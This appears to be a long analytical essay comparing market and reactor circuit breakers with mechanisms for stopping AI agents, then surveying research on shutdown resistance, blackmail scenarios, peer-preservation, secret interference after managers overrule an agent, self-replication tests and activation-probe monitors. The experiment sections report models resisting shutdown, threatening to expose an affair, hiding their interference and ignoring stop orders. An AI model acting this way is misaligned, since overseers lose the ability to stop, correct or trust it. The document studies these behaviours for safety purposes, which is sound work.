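US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in a day. These halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage. The thresholds have changed several times since, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges, the brokerage industry's own regulator and advisers from trading firms. By 2010, the first halt required a 10% fall.

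On 6 May 2010, prices in US markets collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the findings of a joint investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and its counterpart in the futures market. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began an automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the share prices of 500 big companies. The selling program had no price or time limits. Other traders' standing offers to buy had covered about 100,000 contracts that morning. A few minutes after 2:40 they covered about 1,000, and the price fell 5% in roughly five minutes.

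The market-wide halt did not trip because the Dow fell about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold, which in any case did not apply after 2:30 p.m. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that a smaller circuit breaker in the futures exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, after which selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally that restored equilibrium" that day.

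The timing is consistent with CME Group's praise for the pause, although CME Group was judging its own safeguard and a single episode cannot show what would have happened without it. A five-second stop also disrupts very little. But the pause covered only the futures. According to Berman, hundreds of individual shares and funds fell to a penny or less while the futures were already recovering. Trading firms' own automatic pauses came on at different times and took buyers out of the market unevenly, which Berman compared to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits.

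Some of the harm was reversible. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 286 securities, according to SEC testimony, because the prices were at least 60% away from those before the crash.

The exchanges then began pausing trading in any large company's shares that moved 10% or more within five minutes, and later replaced these pauses with price bands. New market-wide rules based on the S&P 500 followed in 2012. A fall of 7% or 13% now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The 15-minute halts can be triggered until 3:25 p.m., which closes the gap that the flash crash exposed.

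Those rules got their first real use in March 2020, when falling prices at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic triggered the 7% halt four times in eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed trading and did no harm. Volatility did settle after each one, but the group could not compare those days with identical days without halts, and its members run the breakers or trade on the markets concerned. It had stronger evidence that the mechanism worked, because trading in all 9,000 or so shares stopped promptly each time. The main exception was futures trading, which CME staff halted manually about a minute late, and roughly 4,400 contracts were traded in the gaps.

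The flash crash is a good analogy for AI agents that trigger harmful reactions in one another. One automated program started it, others reacted in ways nobody had planned, and a halt at a shared marketplace interrupted the chain of reactions. Separate firms also paused, but unevenly, which is a warning for AI companies that each plan to build their own circuit breaker.

The analogy is weaker for the choice of what to measure. The S&P 500 is a widely accepted measure of the market, and a computer recalculates it every second. There is no equivalent index of how dangerous an AI agent's behaviour is. Spending and the number of actions are easy to count, but an agent can do harm while spending little and taking few actions. Even with a good measure, the exchanges raised and lowered their thresholds for 24 years before settling on the present ones. They could also use decades of past prices to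 work out how often a 7% breaker would have tripped. The index has fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times since 1962.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its trading software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

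Knight used a program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in that program counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, and in 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, a setting meant for the new software started the old function on that server. The function no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders.

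The software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw the account filling up soon after the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits.

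Then they tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

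This is the best precedent for a runaway AI agent. The old code had lost its stopping condition, like the agent loops that Hou and colleagues looked for, and the damage grew faster than skilled people could diagnose the cause. The incident also supports using simple external triggers. Comparing the orders entering the program with those leaving it would have exposed the fault within seconds, without anyone needing to understand the code. A cap on an agent's tool calls or spending works the same way.

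But Knight's software had no goals and did not hide its trades, so the case gives little guidance about an agent that conceals its aims. Most of the loss also fell on Knight, which gave the firm a strong reason to stop as soon as it knew how, while a developer whose agent harms strangers may hesitate longer.

### Automatic reactor shutdown

A nuclear reactor has an emergency shutdown, often called a scram, that trips when a measurement such as temperature or pressure leaves its safe range. In most designs it inserts neutron-absorbing rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. Operators do not have to find out what went wrong first. Advocates of AI breakers would likewise like to stop an AI system first and diagnose the problem afterwards.

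Engineers can set the safe range because they understand the physics of the core. They know roughly what happens at each temperature and how long they have to act. Researchers have no comparable theory for working out which values of an AI model's activations are safe.

A reactor also remains dangerous after it stops, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and pumps must go on cooling it. In March 2011 the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck, but all three melted down after a tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems. Similarly, if an operator stops an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records, some records may be in neither the old system nor the new one. A good interruption mechanism therefore needs a plan for the minutes after the stop, and that plan will be different for each kind of work.

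### China's breaker and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and suspended it within a week. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day (SHINE, *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, 2016). On 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, the first halt came at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the market had closed.

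Three days later the same sequence happened faster. According to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and after it ended the index reached the 7% limit in only two minutes. The market closed at 9:59, half an hour after opening. That night the regulator suspended the breaker, saying it was not the main cause of the slump but had a "magnet effect", in which investors sell as prices approach a limit because they fear being unable to sell later.

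Investors had other reasons to sell. The currency had dropped sharply, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The Shanghai market rose 1.97% the day after the breaker's suspension, but the regulator had also announced new limits on those sales, so the rise does not prove that the breaker had caused the selling.

Still, the design was poor. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the two limits were too low and too close together. The United States had made almost the same mistake in October 1997, when its breaker first tripped. The Dow fell 4.5%, trading stopped for half an hour, and after it resumed the index quickly fell to 7.2% below the previous close, which ended trading for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that setting the thresholds low and close together, and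 closing the market at the second, may have added to the selling.

Researchers disagree about how common the magnet effect is. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a study in which Hui Chen of MIT and three colleagues mathematically modelled a market with and without a breaker. In the model, a halt leaves investors stuck with shares while news keeps arriving. Some sell early to avoid this, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. The researchers then examined E-Mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume increased and further falls became more likely.

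Those findings fit the model, but a market that has just fallen 6% is usually in turmoil whether or not it has a breaker. Evidence from the March 2020 halts goes against the model. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. It concluded that neither threshold acted as a magnet.

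Both sides may be right, because they looked at different situations. The American halts in March 2020 lasted 15 minutes, and being unable to sell for that long is not very frightening. China's second halt lasted for the rest of the day, as did the one in 1997. A 20% fall now ends American trading for the day, but the market had not come close to one under the present rules, so the Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about that threshold. The evidence that American breakers are harmless therefore does not cover the kind of halt that seems to have caused trouble in China. Chen also recommends looser thresholds for markets that are naturally more volatile, and would rather detect disorderly trading directly than rely on price alone.

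The magnet effect occurs only when someone anticipates the breaker. Traders can do this, unlike a reactor core or Knight's software, so markets are a better analogy for capable AI agents than they first appear. An agent stuck in a loop will hit a spending limit without reacting to it in advance. An agent that plans ahead and knows about the limit might change its behaviour as it gets close, for example by hurrying to finish its task. We cannot tell from market data whether current models do this.

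Tomašev and colleagues, who propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, would keep the monitoring details secret from the agents. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds and rehearse halts with trading firms several times a year, which is part of the reason the 2020 halts went smoothly. Secrecy would make an AI circuit breaker harder to anticipate, but it would also make it harder for the companies that depend on the breaker to test it.

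Stock exchanges can also keep halts short to reduce traders' incentive to rush to trade before a halt, and operators could likewise keep stops short for an AI agent caught in an accidental loop. Keeping a stop short is much harder when the agent may be working against its operators, because the stop has to last until the threat is contained. An agent that expects a long or permanent stop has the most reason to act before it happens.

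## Experiments on whether models overrun their goals or resist shutdown

Years before anyone had a capable AI system to test, theorists asked under what conditions a machine would let people switch it off. Their answers suggest what to look for in the experiments.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what she values. The robot can act at once, which is worth some amount U to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait, so that she can switch it off if she chooses.

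If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or max(U, 0) for short. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she blocks the plan whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore gains 4.5 by leaving its off switch alone, even without obedience built in as a separate goal.

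The gain disappears as the robot becomes more certain, and it can turn into a loss if the person makes mistakes. The last column below assumes that she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 7.89 |
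| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is unsure should defer even to a fallible person, but one that is 99% sure should override her if she errs more than about 1.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that deferring to a person can be the wrong choice even when she is perfectly rational. In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, she cannot tell which kind she is approving. Modern code would crash the old system, so if she has the old system she always refuses, even when the code would have worked.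 The assistant serves her better by running code for the old system without asking.

Nobody builds language models to maximise U for a particular person, so the game does not describe them directly. But it suggests that resistance should fall when people make it clear that they want the system to stop, and should be strongest when the system is confident and the people in charge look mistaken.

### Learning from interruptions

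*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, considers machines that learn by trial and error and might learn to avoid interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in.

Suppose sorting earns 6 points and fetching earns 10, but rain interrupts half the fetching trips, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. The average trip then earns 5, so a robot using Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from what actually followed each choice, will end up staying indoors. Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, rates each choice by the best action available afterwards, whether or not the robot got to take it. It still rates a trip at 10, so the interruptions do not teach the robot to avoid trips. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning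 is safely interruptible in this sense, as long as the robot keeps exploring, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

The proof covers what a machine learns from past interruptions, but not machines that foresee an interruption and plan around it. It also does not automatically apply to language models, because developers mostly train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did.

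### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's shutdown problem concerns agents that plan ahead. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's main theorem, which rests on six assumptions. If they hold, an agent that prefers the future in which it keeps running will reliably try to prevent the button press, and one that prefers the future after shutdown will try to cause it.

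Suppose an agent expects to achieve 8 if it keeps running and 3 if it is shut down, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected achievement is 5.5. If it can reduce the chance of a press to 10%, its expected achievement rises to 7.5. An agent therefore has a reason to interfere unless it values the two outcomes equally.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it covers the case people worry about, in which someone asks the agent to stop because it is about to cause a catastrophe. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. The theorem also assumes that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, but an agent with any regard for people's wishes would care once they had told it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting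 than leave it, but drops it when asked.

Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that a model is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Most of those goals favour staying on in an unfamiliar situation, because there are many ways to stay on and only one way to shut down. Thorstad argues that real models generalise from what they have learned, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

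One proposed solution is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games, and the agents learned to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without favouring longer games. Thorstad objects that such an agent is as likely to choose a short run as a long one even when the long one would accomplish far more. Whether neutrality is worth that loss depends on how strongly ordinary models resist shutdown, which cannot be determined from theory.

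### Models that do not know when to stop

A model can show runaway behaviour without resisting shutdown. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would keep increasing a quantity after more of it had stopped being useful, as in Wiener's bottle factory. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each played four simple text games ten times, with 100 turns per game. In one game, the model had to keep two levels near a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. Each turn, the model saw the levels, its earlier moves and its scores, and replied with the amount to add to each level.

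Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one level to manage, but with two they often coped for a while and then let one climb without limit. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini increased its additions to the second level by 5 at a time (15, 20, 25 and so on), with few interruptions. By turn 99 it was adding 325 to a level that was already more than 10,000 above the target. Under the scoring rules, that move gained 325 points and lost over 100,000.

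In another game, the model divided 10 units a turn between two goals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but by turn 11 it was putting all 10 units into the first goal, and it was still doing so at turn 100. By then the total for the first goal had reached 1,076, while the total for the second was stuck at 154. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance improved results but did not eliminate the failures.

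Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these models resemble runaway optimisers, since they seemed to understand the task at first and had plenty of room left in their context windows. They also suggest that a model trained to predict text may simply continue the pattern of its own recent moves, which closely fits the sequence 15, 20, 25. The cause matters much less for stopping the model than for fixing it. A breaker set to trip at 50 above the target would have ended the worst run by turn 26.

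The experiment does not show how common the problem is, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs and no overall failure rates. Some runs went well throughout, and both models were small and are now old. Larger models did better in a comparable test, *Cooperate or Collapse*, in which several copies of a model share a fishery for 12 simulated months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock alive for the whole year. GPT-4o mini and all the Llama and Qwen models failed, usually because they took more than 70% of the fish in the first harvest.

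Longer business simulations produced stranger failures. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, an agent manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Even the best models sometimes failed, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule, and they rarely recovered. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention that the agents' messages could become increasingly threatening when things went badly. These were mainly failures of competence, and agents have become more competent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that runs a real office shop at a profit.

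### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known tests of shutdown resistance come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit, where Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

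This is less alarming than it sounds, because Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think that stopping mattered more. When it added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger version, which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the stricter wording. Palisade varied where the instruction appeared as well as what it said, which may explain the difference. If so, a shutdown mechanism that depends on the model's cooperation may also depend on where the instruction appears.

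A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to find out why models resisted shutdown. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several conditions.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
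| Complying took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so Gemini's 7% does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Some failures were misunderstandings, in which the model stopped doing anything because it thought shutting down required that. The clearest instructions therefore also explained how to comply. With those instructions, o3 and o4-mini showed no resistance in 500 runs each.

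Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from conflicting instructions and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini's chain of thought also suggested that it often believed the shutdown was part of the puzzle. It raised this possibility in 33% of the failures without a warning and in 89% of the failures with a warning, which were fewer.

Palisade's researchers accept that ambiguous instructions may play a part, but according to Live Science, they think this "can't be the whole explanation". Their clarified prompts had not completely removed the resistance. Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's own prompts.

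A reader of the Google DeepMind post raised a different objection, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. He added that explicit instructions can outweigh that reasoning for now, but developers cannot write one for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers replied that the test shows only reasoning about a particular task, which is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation.

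An operator whose agent will not stop has the same problem on either side of that distinction. Emergency stops usually come in the middle of a task, which is when these models complied least, and an 84% success rate after a warning would be poor for any emergency system. But Thorstad is right that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, and that the results from most of the thirteen models give little support to the idea that resistance is widespread. The results are a good reason to put the stopping mechanism outside the model, though they give little reason to expect a catastrophe.

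### Blackmail and the ape-language comparison

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in more dramatic situations. In its most famous scenario, an agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In another scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could let an executive die.

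According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, models continued to blackmail even when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings, and sometimes did so when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to sign. Those researchers were eager to find language, relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked control conditions. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in studies of AI scheming, along with a habit of describing models' outputs in terms of human motives.

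The comparison is fair for some of the evidence. The blackmail rates come from repeated runs on many models, so they are more than anecdotes, but the researchers wrote a scenario that strongly favoured one outcome. Google DeepMind tested a condition in which shutdown came after the task, which is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues wanted, and found no resistance.

Anthropic's later work also supports the idea that the models were playing a role. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about fictional AIs. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved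 AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. But role-play is only a partial defence, because an agent with access to a real email account would still send the emails while playing a role.

These rates are out of date for Claude. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. How much these scores mean depends on how Anthropic achieved them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but adding explanations of the values involved reduced it to 3%. They got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. This is encouraging because those conversations look nothing like the test.

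Training on scenarios like the test is riskier, since it can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the training work, concedes that the company's audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic action by Claude.

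### Newer models, and resistance on behalf of others

A model may also resist the shutdown of another model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them sometimes acted to protect another AI, although nobody had given them that goal. Their misconduct ranged from deliberate errors to interference with the shutdown process.

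*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that they protect other AIs from shutdown, and found that the effect was stronger when the two AIs had worked well together. But the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much. The behaviour could therefore reflect the way people write about colleagues, and may have little to do with loyalty among machines.

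Researchers also continue to dispute the role of prompts. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind finding that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the prompt did not stress the importance of the model's goal. The team noted that businesses hardly ever use such language. Dawn Song, whose group ran the peer-preservation tests, replied that her prompts had not contained it either. This makes her results harder to dismiss on that ground, though the test situations were still artificial.

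Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in the models of summer 2026, using simulations in which another AI played the people. They ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, the agent works on an AI research project and objects to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.

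This is the second pattern from the off-switch game. The agents had firmly concluded that the experiment was wrong, and many acted on their own judgement even though their managers disagreed. Telling such an agent clearly what its managers want may not help, because it already has that information.

Two individual runs give more direct evidence about whether models stop when told to. In one, the instructions told Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply gracefully with any shutdown. When its operator began winding it down, it acted to preserve itself, and it secretly kept doing so after the operator told it to undo what it had done. In the other, GPT-5.5 found evidence that the user was cheating his investors. The user told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. Many people would sympathise with the warning, but an agent that ignores a stop order for good reasons could also ignore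 one when it has misunderstood the situation.

Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models, which matters if automatic monitors are to raise the alarm. The judges read records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and had to say whether that model had complied, so the correct answer was always no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time when told that answering no would lead to training against such refusals, and 3.3% of the time when told the reverse. With a stricter definition of compliance, it answered correctly 92.2% of the time. Other companies' models made far fewer errors under the original wording, between 1.1% and 14.4%, but the researchers had chosen records involving values that Claude models tend to defend.

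None of these numbers is an estimate of how often agents misbehave at work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models, so a model's low score may mean only that they did not find a scenario in which it fails. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility of a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs on the research project, but it hid its interference only slightly more often in those runs than in the rest.

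### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench in 2025 to measure models' ability to copy themselves, not their inclination to do so. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the job into obtaining resources, acquiring a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer and keeping it running. They tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models succeeded at many parts of the job and were improving quickly, but the researchers found no credible threat of self-replication at the time. A model that can do most of the steps may still be unable to copy itself, since it needs all of them.

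That conclusion predates a Palisade test of May 2026 in which an Anthropic model replicated itself in 81% of attempts, according to Live in the Future. The conditions were very favourable. The researchers told the model to replicate, and the target machines had chips capable of running a model and weaknesses that a competent administrator would have fixed. Nobody reviewed the commands. A model acting alone would first have to find suitable machines, and somebody might notice.

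The test shows that a model can copy itself under easy conditions when asked to. It does not show that a model would do so unprompted, but the scenario of a self-copying model does not depend on that. The need for powerful chips has helped limit where copies could run, but that limit may not last. Anthropic has since reported experiments suggesting that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and Android televisions. Copies on these devices would be harder to shut down than copies on rented servers, which a hosting company can switch off, because nobody has a list of everyone's devices.

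## Experiments on detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal state

The tests of shutdown and blackmail recorded what models did once they acted. An operator who wants to step in sooner needs evidence from before the act. The model's activations are an obvious place to look because they exist before the model finishes writing a harmful answer or tool call. The computer has already calculated them, so reading them takes very little extra computation. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) measured how much for agents built on four models with freely downloadable weights. Checking one action with a probe took 56,000 to 130,000 arithmetic operations, about a hundred-millionth of the computation the agent had used to produce the action.

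A detector can recognise behaviour already under way, such as a lie the model is telling, or predict behaviour that has not begun. What an operator can do with the reading depends on which of these it provides. There is also a short interval between the two, after the model has worked out what to do in its reasoning but before it has done it. Most of the impressive results are about recognition, whereas the objection that nobody can reliably foresee bad behaviour from internal signals is about prediction.

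A detector that recognises a harmful tool call as the model writes it can prevent the harm without having to predict it, because the call does nothing until the harness runs it. Such a detector helps much less when the text itself does the harm, or when the damage builds up over many steps that each look harmless.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers label each example text 1 if it shows the behaviour they want to detect and 0 otherwise. They run each text through the model and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, x, for each token.

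The probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the list has only three numbers (2, −1 and 0.5), with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score is σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the total penalty across all examples, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A harmful example with score p has a penalty of −ln(p), so a score of 0.62 gives a penalty of 0.48 and a score of 0.99 gives only 0.01. A harmless example has a penalty of −ln(1 − p), which is smaller when the score is lower.

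During deployment, the probe scores each new token, and the software combines these into one score for the whole prompt, answer or step. If this combined score exceeds the threshold, the software can halt the model or pass the case to a larger model or a person.

This procedure uses no information about what the labels mean, so probes can respond to irrelevant patterns, such as a word that happens to be common in one group of examples.

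### The circuit-breaker training method of 2024

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead used activations to alter the model so that it would break down when it started to produce harmful output.

They prepared one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations, then trained a copy of the model with two aims. On the harmful set, the copy's activations should have nothing in common with the original's. On the ordinary set, they should stay as close to the original's as possible. The penalty for the first aim is

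max(0, cos(r_original, r_copy))

where r stands for the activations. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the copy's activations away from the original's until they are unrelated. Training starts with all the emphasis on the harmful set and ends with equal emphasis on both.

The method cut the rate at which Llama 3 8B complied with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten test conditions, most of them deliberate attacks. The model's score on a standard test of conversation barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. Later that year, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the method was far less robust to one class of attack than Zou and colleagues had reported.

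Unlike the stock exchange circuit breakers that share its name, this method has no threshold and notifies nobody. If an agent's harmful output turns into nonsense, the harness may continue to the next step, and the operator may never learn that anything happened. The method also does not predict harmful output, since it responds after the model has started generating it. Zou and colleagues described a wider family of techniques that could monitor harmful activations as well as redirect them, and most later work on interruption has used monitoring.

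### Recognising risky requests

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which an AI's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples and discarded the ambiguous ones. The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers.

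On six varied datasets, including medical notes and requests to use tools, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. Medium-sized language models used as monitors performed similarly but needed about a million times as much compute. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its performance.

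One of the probe's mistakes shows how a single word can trigger a false alarm. The probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

These probes detect whether a situation is high-stakes. They don't detect or predict misconduct by the model, since a question about chest pain is high-stakes whether the model answers it well or badly. An operator can use them to decide which conversations to supervise more closely, but a positive result would be a poor reason to stop a conversation.

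Google has put probes into commercial use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which can run to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averages its token scores missed 99% of these requests in the long prompts.

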